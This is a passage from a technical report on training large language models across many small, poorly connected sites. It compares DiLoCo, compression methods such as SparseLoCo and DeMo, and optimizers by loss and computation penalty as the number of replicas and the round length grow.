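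Overlap methods are more sensitive to long rounds. At H = 75, LACCO's loss was 3.103 and DiLoCo's was 3.016, possibly because the two sets of weights move apart. This matters for small sites because hiding an uncompressed transfer in the example requires H = 340. Kale and colleagues tested both the simple delay and eager updates up to H = 500, but with only two replicas. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 1 billion parameters.

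### Test scores after further training

After this first phase, called pretraining, developers train a model further on conversations and instructions before releasing it. Users care more about how well the finished model performs tasks than about its loss. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) followed a 550-million-parameter model through all these phases. They trained it with nanochat, a small open-source program for building a chatbot, using eight replicas and H = 100.

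The finished DiLoCo model scored 24.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 33.0% for ordinary training. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 24.0% against 43.6%. Both tests offer four answers to nearly every question, so the DiLoCo model did no better than guessing. Switching to ordinary training after pretraining with DiLoCo did not help, and the resulting model scored 24.5% and 24.7% on the two tests. Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo did lasting damage to the model's internal representations.

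Acker and colleagues report a pretraining loss for DiLoCo that is 0.15 to 0.20 above that of ordinary training, although their abstract calls it "competitive". Judging by the Streaming DiLoCo models of similar size, that gap corresponds to a roughly three- to sixfold difference in computation. The finished model may therefore have been poor because pretraining had gone poorly, not because of damage that the loss had concealed. Acker and colleagues took H and the outer settings from published studies instead of tuning them for nanochat, which may explain why their gap is so much larger than others have found.

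*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a better outcome from a larger experiment, in which 5-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens remained competitive with ordinary training after the later phases. It also concludes that further training does not close a gap left by pretraining.

Loss and test scores can still diverge, in either direction. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a variant of DiLoCo that adapts how often the replicas synchronize. When eight replicas fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model this way, the loss was within 0.0021 of ordinary training. Scores on two reasoning and knowledge tests were within 0.7 points, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, was 4.25 points lower. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), where models went through the same data several times, DiLoCo did not consistently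 lower the loss, but it raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by about 1.7 to 3.1% over the best ordinary run with the same number of steps.

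## Sending less data at each synchronization

Local steps reduce how often sites synchronize, but not how much data they send each time. In the 90-billion-parameter example, compressing updates 150-fold could cut each eight-hour exchange over 100 Mbps links to just over three minutes. Sites can compress updates by using fewer bits for each number, leaving out most of the numbers, or replacing large matrices with smaller ones.

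### Fewer bits per number

Quantization rounds each number to one of a few levels, so a site can send a short code for the level instead of the number itself. Two bits allow four levels. Suppose part of an update consists of −0.9, −0.7, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The site divides the range from −1 to 1 into four equal bins and replaces each number with the average of its bin, which gives −0.8, −0.8, −0.15, −0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.8 and 0.8. The eight codes take 16 bits instead of 128. The site must also send the four averages, but they add almost nothing to an update with millions of entries.

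Sending each number in 2 bits instead of 16 would cut the exchange in the example to one hour, and with H = 50 the chips would work 54% of the time instead of 13%. Quantization cannot save much more, because every number needs at least one bit. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a 512-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.70 with 2-bit values, the same as with 32-bit values. With 1-bit values, the loss was 4.79.

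### Only the largest entries

With sparsification, a site sends only some of the entries in its update. For example, if the entries are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7, 0.2, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.15, a site that sends only the two largest in absolute value sends 0.9 and −0.7, along with their positions. The receiving sites treat the other six as zero.

The two largest entries account for 94% of the sum of the squares, which measures how far the update moves the weights. Two entries picked at random would account for 25% on average. When Sarfi and colleagues compared the two choices in training, sending the largest 1.56% of entries gave a loss of 2.74, and sending a random 1.56% gave 3.05. Sites can agree on random positions in advance instead of sending them, but even sending four times as many random entries gave a loss of 2.93.

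### Low-rank approximation

Most of a model's weights, and so most of the entries in an update, are in large matrices. If a matrix has the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9), every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so a site can send that row and the multipliers 2, 1 and 3, which makes six numbers instead of nine. The number of such pairs, each made of a row and its multipliers, is called the rank. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, 32 pairs contain 524,288 numbers, 128 times fewer than the 67 million entries in the full matrix.

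Real updates do not fit this pattern exactly, so the sites send the pairs of smaller matrices that come closest. PowerSGD, the best-known method of this kind, finds them with an approximate calculation that takes little compute. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, says in its slides that this reduces the data sent by a factor of 10 to 100. It also notes that sites can average the smaller matrices directly, so the result stays the same size however many sites take part.

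Test results differ on how low the rank can be. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) lists rank 4 as stable, with a loss at most 2% higher. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, found that ranks below 16 substantially harmed a 300-million-parameter model. They settled on rank 32, which cut the data sent by a factor of about 26, and had to train without compression for the first 1,000 steps to keep the run stable.

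### Error feedback

All these methods discard part of the update. With error feedback, each site stores what it did not send and adds it to its next update:

sent = compressed version of (update + store)

new store = update + store − sent

Suppose a model has two weights, each round's update is (0.8, 0.3), and the site sends only the larger entry:

| Round | Update + store | Sent | New store |
|---|---|---|---|
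| 1 | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.3) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | (0.8, 0) |

The second weight gets its full 0.9 in round 3. Without the store, it would never change.

The drawback is that stored values are out of date when they arrive. In *SCAPE*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 345-million-parameter model with AdamW and switched to sending only the top 10% of entries at step 10,000. The gap to an uncompressed run widened quickly, then narrowed slowly. They attribute this to large entries that disturbed AdamW's running averages when they arrived after waiting several steps. Some methods therefore shrink the stored values each round. If they shrink by 5% per round, about 60% of an entry is left after ten rounds.

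At 32 bits per entry, the store would also take 360 GB of memory in the example, nearly all of the 380 GB that each site has to spare. A site can move it off the chips during the local steps, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did in *Covenant-72B*.

### DeMo

Peng and colleagues developed DeMo at Nous Research, a company that trains models over the internet, and the University of Texas. The sites still synchronize at every step, but they exchange a small part of their momentum instead of the whole gradient. Each step works as follows:

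1. Each site adds its new gradient to its own momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 entries and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. This describes each block as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns.
3. It sends the strengths of the k strongest patterns in each block.
4. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from its momentum.
5. Every site averages what all the sites sent, reverses the transform, and moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of the result.

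DeMo uses its momentum to store error feedback, so it needs no extra memory for this. The transform helps because each pattern covers a whole block, so a few patterns slightly change every weight in the block. Sarfi and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from working in blocks. When they kept the blocks but removed the transform, DeMo's loss rose only from 2.83 to 2.87.

With k = 8, DeMo cut the upload for a 300-million-parameter model from 637 MB per step to 7.5 MB, a factor of 85. It kept one entry in 512, but each took about 96 bits including its position, compared with 16 bits for an ordinary gradient entry. After 100 billion tokens, the model scored slightly higher on three tests of everyday reasoning and school science than one trained using AdamW with standard settings. But when Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly in shorter runs, it outperformed DeMo over the same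 number of steps.

DeMo would not be enough for the small sites in the example. Sending 85 times less data would cut each exchange from eight hours to 5.6 minutes, but a step takes only 85 seconds, so the chips would work 20% of the time.

### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues developed, combines local steps, sparsification, quantization and error feedback. In each round, a site takes H steps with AdamW and calculates its pseudo-gradient Δ, as in DiLoCo. It then updates its store e and the shared weights θ:

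e ← 0.95e + Δ

sent = the k largest entries of e in each block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits

e ← e − sent

θ ← θ − α × (average of what all sites sent)

Here α is the outer learning rate, and there is no outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues first tried to sparsify ordinary DiLoCo updates, but the loss rose sharply when they sent few entries, with or without error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum kept repeating the few large entries that were sent.

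In SparseLoCo, the store replaces the momentum, since small movements in a recurring direction add up there until they are large enough to send. Two experiments support this explanation. Removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868, but the loss was 2.761 when each site kept its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of its entries after every round.

The table shows losses for a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens:

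| Method | Entries sent | H = 15 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
| SparseLoCo | 1.56% | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| SparseLoCo | 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| SparseLoCo | 12.5% | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| SparseLoCo | 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |

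At H = 15, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo and nearly matched ordinary training while sending 3.12% of entries. Compression added only 0.03% to the computation. With longer rounds, the sites had to send more entries to get a good result, probably because more of the weights change substantially.

The savings from local steps and sparsification therefore cannot be combined without hurting training. At H = 50 and 1.56%, the loss was 2.89, only slightly lower than the 2.91 that ordinary training reached with a 178-million-parameter model and about an eighth of the computation.

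SparseLoCo also worked on a mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its weights for each token. The model had 645 million parameters, 273 million of them active per token. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.741 when the sites sent 3.12% of entries, compared with 2.739 for ordinary training and 2.803 for DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues had tuned ordinary training and DiLoCo for this model but reused SparseLoCo's earlier settings.

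### Baselines behind the ratios

Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B and report a compression ratio of more than 146. The sites sent 64 of the 4,096 entries in each block, using 2 bits for each entry's value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. An uncompressed block takes 131,072 bits at 32 bits per entry, which gives a ratio of 146. Many runs already send gradients at 16 bits, and against that baseline the ratio is 73. Positions make up six-sevenths of the compressed traffic. The best possible code would need about 7.4 bits per position instead of 12, which would raise the ratio from 73 to 109.

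Compressing gradients from 16 bits to 1 can reduce the data sent by at most a factor of 16. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* reports a 32-fold reduction for one-bit methods relative to 16-bit gradients, a figure that would be correct for a 32-bit baseline.

Some compression ratios cover a single synchronization and others cover a whole run. In Sarfi and colleagues' experiment, sites synchronized every 15 steps (H = 15) and sent 3.12% of entries, which made each update 59 times smaller than a 16-bit gradient. Because they also synchronized 15 times less often, they sent almost 900 times less data over the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) multiplies two 100-fold savings in the same way and describes a 10,000-fold reduction as likely to be possible. These ratios measure only the data sent, and the model may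 still learn less from each step.

Percentages of loss can also be misleading, because a small increase in loss can correspond to a large increase in computation. A 1% increase on a loss of 2.7 is 0.027, which corresponds to about 30% more computation by the rough conversion from the Streaming DiLoCo experiments. Rahman assumes that 150-fold compression wastes only 1% of the computation.

### Tests in combination and at scale

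Researchers have compared these methods with ordinary training mostly on small models. The largest such test of SparseLoCo trained a model with 2 billion parameters, using 16 replicas and H = 50. SparseLoCo sent 6.25% of entries and reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training. Zheng and colleagues left out 99% of entries without harming models of up to 500 million parameters, but they synchronized at every step inside one supercomputer.

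SparseLoCo also works when the model is synchronized one fragment at a time, as in Streaming DiLoCo. In a 1-billion-parameter model, sending a third of the layers at a time cut peak traffic to a third and left the loss at 2.51. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo to models whose layers are divided into stages.

Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. Covenant-72B has no counterpart trained at a single site on the same data, and Sarfi and colleagues consider such a comparison too expensive to be practical. Rahman's 1% estimate relies on the Covenant-72B run. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes a partial training run that used a method called DiLoCoX to train a 107-billion-parameter model over simulated 1 Gbps links. Its developers claim a 357-fold speedup with "negligible degradation", but the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for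 ordinary training.

*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* recommends combining 50 to 500 local steps with at least 64-fold compression, and advises developers to recheck the model's quality at the number of steps they choose.

### The 90-billion-parameter example with compression

With H = 50 and 150-fold compression, each round in the example has 71 minutes of training and 3.2 minutes of transfer. The chips work 96% of the time, and the run takes 186 days instead of 3.8 years. With Covenant-72B's settings, which compress the example's 16-bit updates 73-fold, the chips would work 92% of the time.

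Both figures assume that each site downloads no more than it uploads. With sparsification, the sites choose different entries, so their average has more nonzero entries than any single update. If ten sites each download the other nine updates separately, an exchange takes 16 minutes at 150-fold compression, and the chips work 82% of the time. At 73-fold compression, it takes 33 minutes, and the chips work 68% of the time. Peng and colleagues describe the same problem with DeMo: with eight sites and k = 32, each site sends 128 times fewer entries than in ordinary training but receives only 16 times fewer. Zheng and colleagues avoid it by making all chips send entries from the same positions.

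The sites could hide these transfers by training during them, since even 33 minutes is less than half a round. Stronger compression would then save no time, but it could still make the model worse. The table combines the example's timing, without overlap and with equal uploads and downloads, with the losses of the 512-million-parameter model at H = 50:

| Entries sent | Compression from 16 bits | Share of time chips work | Loss of the small model |
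|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 146-fold | 96% | 2.97 |
| 1.56% | 73-fold | 92% | 2.89 |
| 3.12% | 37-fold | 84% | 2.83 |
| 6.25% | 18-fold | 73% | 2.79 |

Sending 0.78% of entries instead of 6.25% lets the chips do about 30% more work per day, but it raises the small model's loss by 0.18, and making up for that would take several times as much computation. A 90-billion-parameter model may tolerate compression much better, though nobody has measured this against an equivalent single-site run. When the chips are working 96% of the time, waiting adds only eight days to the run, and the remaining penalty is mainly that the model learns less from each operation.

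## Why quality falls as the number of sites grows

The model also learns less from each operation as the number of replicas grows. This matters most for networks of small sites because, if each site holds one replica, smaller sites mean more replicas for the same total computation.

### Smaller batches and diverging copies

Suppose a run has a fixed amount of data and a total batch of one million tokens per step. A single replica computes each gradient from the whole batch. If the batch is split evenly among 100 replicas, each computes its gradient from 10,000 tokens, and the random error in that gradient has 100 times the variance.

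In ordinary data parallelism, the chips average their gradients before they update the weights, so most of the extra noise in each chip's gradient cancels out. With local steps, each replica updates its weights using its own noisy gradients before any averaging. Averaging the weights later cancels much of the random movement, but the noise also makes the replicas drift further apart, so the gradients they compute are less accurate for the averaged weights.

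A developer can avoid the smaller batches by giving each new replica as many tokens per step as the existing ones. The total batch then grows with the number of replicas and soon passes the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens add little to each step.

### How critical batch size limits the number of replicas

In the 90-billion-parameter example, ten sites already reach the estimated critical batch size of 10 million tokens. The table applies the earlier formula for improvement per step to larger networks of sites, where each site still processes one million tokens and synchronizes with the others at every step. It leaves out transfer time.

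| Sites | Progress per step, relative to ten sites | Length of the run | Total computation, relative to ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 178 days | 1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 98 days | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 90 days | 50 |

However many sites the developer adds, the run never takes less than half as long as with ten.

The developer could instead divide the 10 million tokens among more sites. With 1,000 sites, each would process 10,000 tokens per step, or about five texts of 2,048 tokens, a common length in these experiments. A step would take 0.85 seconds instead of 85. Fifty local steps would take 43 seconds, but an exchange with 150-fold compression would still take 3.2 minutes, so the chips would work only 18% of the time. To keep the chips working 96% of the time again, the sites would have to take 5,000 local steps per round. With 10,000 sites, each would get only 1,000 tokens per step,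 about half a text.

DiLoCo loosens this limit somewhat. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured which total batch gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. This measure is closely related to the critical batch size, but the critical batch size balances speed against computation. The best total batch grew in proportion to the number of replicas to the power of 0.34. Eight replicas therefore work best with about twice the total batch of one replica, so each replica's batch is about a quarter the size. If the formula held for 1,000 replicas, the best total batch would be about ten times that of a single replica, and each replica's batch would be about 1% the size.

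### Measurements with up to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues at Google ran the most thorough study of how DiLoCo's loss depends on model size and the number of replicas. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight replicas. Every model of a given size saw the same amount of data, generally 20 tokens per parameter, and the replicas synchronized every 30 steps. For each combination, they searched for the best batch size and learning rates. They then used these results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

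The table shows the loss for a selection of these models:

| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

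DiLoCo with one replica did slightly better than ordinary training at every size. The 2023 DiLoCo experiments had shown the same benefit from the outer update. But the advantage depends on the settings. When Charles and colleagues used a different formula to choose the settings for the 10-billion-parameter model, DiLoCo with one replica reached a loss of 2.103, which is worse than ordinary training.

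The penalty for using more replicas shrinks as the model grows. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With four replicas, the gap fell from 2.0% to 0.3% over the same range, but it was still 0.3% at 10 billion parameters. The gap may have stopped shrinking because Charles and colleagues did not tune the largest models directly.

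They summarized the DiLoCo results in one formula, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

In this formula, each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by 0.8%. A developer can offset this by training a larger model on proportionally more data. To cancel the effect of M replicas, the model must grow by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or M^0.118. Computation grows with the square of model size, so it must increase by a factor of M^0.236, which is 1.6 for eight replicas. However, the formula applies the same percentage to every model size, while the penalty in the table shrinks as models grow.

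Evidence on longer runs is mostly encouraging. Charles and colleagues also trained models on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of data, with up to four replicas, and the differences between methods hardly changed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that its 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than an ordinarily trained one after 26 billion tokens, but better after 260 billion and 1.3 trillion.

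Results conflict on whether larger models also tolerate longer rounds. Charles and colleagues found that the loss rose less with H in larger models, for H up to 300. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, raising H to 1,000 had little effect on a 160-million-parameter model but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The 160-million-parameter model trained on a different dataset from the 600-million-parameter one, which may explain part of the difference.

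### From 1.5 times the computation to 6 times

The factor of 1.5 in computation that Epoch AI gives for going from one replica to eight is its reading of the results of Charles and colleagues. Epoch AI extends it "naively" to 10,000 replicas by applying it to every eightfold increase. Since 10,000 is 8 to the power of 4.43, the result is:

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

By this estimate, a run with 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computation as a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

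The estimate depends heavily on the starting factor, which the data do not determine precisely. Using the fitted curve for ordinary training to convert the gap between eight replicas and ordinary training gives a factor of 2.2 at 35 million parameters, 1.4 at 550 million and 1.25 at 2.4 billion. Extending the factor of 1.25 to 10,000 replicas would give a penalty of 2.7, while the 1.6 from the formula above would give about 9.

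The penalty may also grow faster than a constant factor for each eightfold increase. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one replica to two added 0.006 to the loss, from two to four added 0.009, and from four to eight added 0.019. Charles and colleagues tried three other formulas, and the one that best predicted the losses at 2.4 billion parameters has an exponent for N that changes in proportion to M. With enough replicas, that formula predicts that larger models do worse than smaller ones. Experiments with at most eight replicas cannot show which formula, if any, holds for thousands.

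A later experiment tests the first part of the extrapolation. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained a 512-million-parameter model with DiLoCo and AdamW. With eight replicas, its loss was 2.691, compared with 2.646 for ordinary training, which is consistent with a penalty factor of about 1.5. For 64 replicas, Epoch AI's method predicts a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, but the measured loss was 2.881, almost the same as ordinary training achieved with a 178-million-parameter model (2.880) and an eighth of the computation. The penalty with AdamW was therefore about eightfold at 64 replicas, more than the sixfold penalty Epoch AI estimated for 10,000.

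A frontier-scale run may lose less, because the penalty shrinks in larger models. The penalty also depends heavily on the optimizer, the method that turns gradients into weight updates.

### SparseLoCo with more replicas

Sarfi and colleagues also compared SparseLoCo with DiLoCo at 16 and 32 replicas, again using models with 512 million parameters. For SparseLoCo, the table gives the result from whichever fraction of entries sent worked best in each case. Ordinary training reached 2.69.

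| Local steps (H) | Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 15 | SparseLoCo | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

SparseLoCo has a lower loss than DiLoCo at 8 replicas, but its advantage does not grow consistently with more replicas. At H = 100, going from 8 replicas to 32 raised SparseLoCo's loss by 0.20 and DiLoCo's by 0.18, so the two lost quality at about the same rate.

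Adding replicas also reduces quality more when rounds are longer. At H = 15, going from 8 replicas to 32 raised SparseLoCo's loss by 0.07, about a third as much as at H = 100. Networks of small sites have many replicas and need long rounds because their links are slow, so they face both problems at once. The 72-billion-parameter run that used SparseLoCo had at most 20 replicas.

### MuLoCo and IsoLoCo

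Other researchers have changed how the replicas calculate or combine their updates. The update to a weight matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength, called a singular value. A few strong patterns often dominate. The optimizer Muon gives all the patterns the same strength. MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon instead of AdamW for the local steps. According to Belilovsky and colleagues, MuLoCo's developers argue that the dominant patterns differ between replicas and partly conflict when the replicas average their updates.

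IsoLoCo, the method in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, keeps AdamW for the local steps and changes the outer update. Once per round, it separates the average pseudo-gradient into patterns and replaces each pattern's strength with the mean of all the strengths, so 9, 2 and 1 would all become 4. It then applies Nesterov momentum as usual. A Muon-like outer update, which based the strength on the shape of the matrix instead of the mean, gave a loss 3.4% higher than IsoLoCo's. The size of the outer update therefore seems to matter as well as the balance between patterns.

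### Mean mismatch and noise

Belilovsky and colleagues explain the effect of the optimizer by comparing the replicas' average update with the update that ordinary training would make on average. Apart from a scaling factor, the expected squared error in any direction is:

(mean mismatch)² + variance of the average update

The mean mismatch is a systematic error, so it would remain if the developer repeated the round many times with different data and averaged the results. The variance measures the noise from the particular data that each replica saw.

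Splitting training across replicas changes the size of the steps, because optimizers such as AdamW do not scale their steps in proportion to the gradients. AdamW divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Suppose two replicas calculate gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight. Ordinary training averages them to 1, then squares that to get 1. The replicas square their own gradients first, which gives 9 and 1, or 5 on average, so they divide by larger numbers and take smaller steps. This happens even if the replicas start from the same weights and synchronize after every step, so it does not depend on the replicas drifting apart.

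At every step, AdamW multiplies the weight of older values in its running average by a factor called β₂. For a fixed β₂, Belilovsky and colleagues derive an upper limit on the mismatch that grows in proportion to the number of replicas minus one. They keep the limit from growing by raising β₂ as the batches shrink, so that the average always covers the same number of tokens. A β₂ of 0.99 with eight replicas, for example, becomes about 0.9987 with 64. With 64 replicas of the 512-million-parameter model, this change alone lowered DiLoCo's loss from 2.884 to 2.849 and IsoLoCo's from 2.734 to 2.702. IsoLoCo then did better than MuLoCo.

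The harm from noise depends on its direction, because the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the noise in an update has a total variance of 10, split between two directions, and the loss curves 100 times as sharply in the first as in the second. If each direction has a variance of 5, the noise raises the loss in proportion to 5 × 100 + 5 × 1, or 505. If the first has a variance of 9 and the second has 1, the result is 901.

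Whitening transforms updates so that their noise is equally strong in every direction, which minimizes the noise in the noisiest direction for a given total variance. AdamW does not whiten updates, because it adjusts each entry separately and leaves the correlations between entries in place. The optimizers SOAP and SPlus track how the rows and columns of the gradients vary together. They use this to rotate each update to axes where its entries are nearly uncorrelated, even out the entries, and rotate the result back. To even out the entries, SOAP divides each one by an estimate of its typical size. SPlus keeps only each entry's sign, so it doesn't need these estimates, which become less reliable as each replica's batch shrinks.

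Measurements on a 178-million-parameter model fit this explanation. With 64 replicas, the loss curved 460 to 730 times as sharply in AdamW's noisiest direction as in a random direction. The figure was 47 to 100 for Muon, 4 to 5 for SOAP and 1.5 for SPlus. In the noisiest directions, the squared mean mismatch was 7.5 to 19% as large as the variance, so Belilovsky and colleagues focus on reducing noise. But they measured that ratio with only eight replicas, and the mismatch may matter more with 96. They also measured each optimizer on a model trained with that optimizer, so the comparison does not prove that uneven noise caused the differences in loss.

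Belilovsky and colleagues also trained models with one local step per round and plain averaging, to separate these effects from drift. AdamW's loss still rose from 2.880 in ordinary training to 3.157 with 64 replicas, while SPlus's rose from 2.853 to 2.912. Synchronizing at every step would therefore not remove the penalty if each replica applied AdamW before averaging. Muon did worst in this test, at 3.417, although it had beaten AdamW with 30 local steps. They suspect that the different outer update explains the reversal.

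### Results with up to 96 replicas

In their main experiments, Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total batch fixed and used 30 local steps per round. The losses for the 512-million-parameter model were:

| Optimizer for local steps | Ordinary training | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 64 replicas | 96 replicas | Increase at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.646 | 2.663 | 2.1% |
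| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.649 | 2.676 | 4.4% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.738 | 2.787 | 7.7% |
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.881 | 2.958 | 12% |

The percentages compare each optimizer with its own ordinary run, which makes SPlus look better than it is. A developer with a single site would choose SOAP, which reached a loss of 2.563 in ordinary training. SPlus had the best result with 96 replicas, but its loss was 3.9% higher than that. Going from 178 million to 512 million parameters took 8.3 times the computation and lowered SOAP's loss in ordinary training from 2.816 to 2.563. At that rate, the 3.9% gap corresponds to a computation penalty of a factor of about 2.4.

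The losses reported for AdamW may be too high. Belilovsky and colleagues say their main comparison already adjusts β₂ to the number of replicas, but it gives AdamW a loss of 2.881 at 64 replicas, while their separate test of the adjustment reached 2.849. Using the lower figure would reduce AdamW's penalty at 64 replicas from about eightfold to about sixfold.

The penalty again shrank with model size. At 64 replicas, SPlus's loss was higher than in its ordinary run by 3.1% with 178 million parameters and by 1.4% with 512 million. AdamW's gap fell from 11% to 9%. However, the larger model had four times the total batch, so each replica processed 33,000 tokens per step instead of 8,000. Part of the improvement may come from this larger batch per replica, which a developer could not maintain while adding replicas indefinitely.

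Small sites may not have enough memory for the best optimizers. SOAP and SPlus store at least two extra numbers for every weight in a large matrix. In the 90-billion-parameter example, these extra numbers would take nearly twice the memory that the chips have to spare. Belilovsky and colleagues recommend IsoLoCo where memory is short, since it needs little more memory than DiLoCo. At 64 replicas, IsoLoCo's loss is 2.702, which is 2.1% higher than the loss from ordinary training with AdamW and 5.4% higher than with SOAP.

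Belilovsky and Thérien are authors of the SparseLoCo, MuLoCo and IsoLoCo papers as well as of the comparison with 96 replicas, so most of the evidence beyond eight replicas comes from one circle of researchers. It also comes from small models:

| Experiment | Most replicas | Largest model at that number | Replicas needed to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 8 | 2.4 billion parameters | 1,250 times as many |
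| Sarfi and colleagues, comparison with ordinary training | 32 | 512 million parameters | 313 times as many |
| Belilovsky and colleagues | 96 | 512 million parameters | 104 times as many |

Even the network of 2,880 small sites in Rahman's model would have 30 times as many replicas as the largest experiment if each site held its own replica. Splitting that experiment's total batch of about 2.1 million tokens among them would give each replica 728 tokens per step, roughly a third of one training text. A larger run could use a larger batch. Several sites could also share one replica, which would reduce the number of replicas but require those sites to exchange data during every step.

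## Training a model too large for one site

A site with 16 H100s can hold a model of about 90 billion parameters. A developer who wants better results than such a model normally gives can train it on much more data, which takes extra computation. The alternative is to split a larger model across several sites that together hold one replica, which takes extra data transfer.

### Memory per parameter

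The earlier figure of 10 bytes per parameter covers 2 bytes for the weight and 8 for AdamW's two running averages. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, which takes 4 bytes, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. The gradient takes another 2 bytes, unless the program discards each gradient as soon as it has applied it. The total is then 14 to 16 bytes per parameter.

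At that rate, 1,280 GB holds 80 to 91 billion parameters, before the chips store any intermediate results. At 14 bytes per parameter, the 90-billion-parameter model in the example would leave only 20 GB for those results.

A site can hold a larger model if it keeps part of this data in ordinary server memory and loads it when needed. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) compared this with dividing the layers among machines with 500 Mbps links. Using server memory took 24% less time for a model with fairly narrow layers, but 62% more for layers as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020.

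### Training a smaller model on more data

The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, gives the cost of using a model that is too small:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can go below, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Exponents of 0.35 for both terms are close to published estimates and fit the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio the second and third terms are equal.

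Training a 270-billion-parameter model on 5.4 trillion tokens takes 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the developer wants to reach the same loss but can fit only 90 billion parameters at a site. With a third of the parameters, the second term grows by a factor of 3^0.35, or 1.47. To keep the loss the same, the third term has to shrink to 0.53 times its original size, which takes 6.1 times as much data. Each token takes a third as much computation to process, so the total computation roughly doubles, to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

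The cost rises steeply as the gap widens:

| Model to match | Tokens the 90-billion-parameter model needs | Computation, relative to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 180 billion parameters | 9 trillion | 1.25 |
| 270 billion | 33 trillion | 2.0 |
| 360 billion | 118 trillion | 4.1 |
| 450 billion | 509 trillion | 11 |

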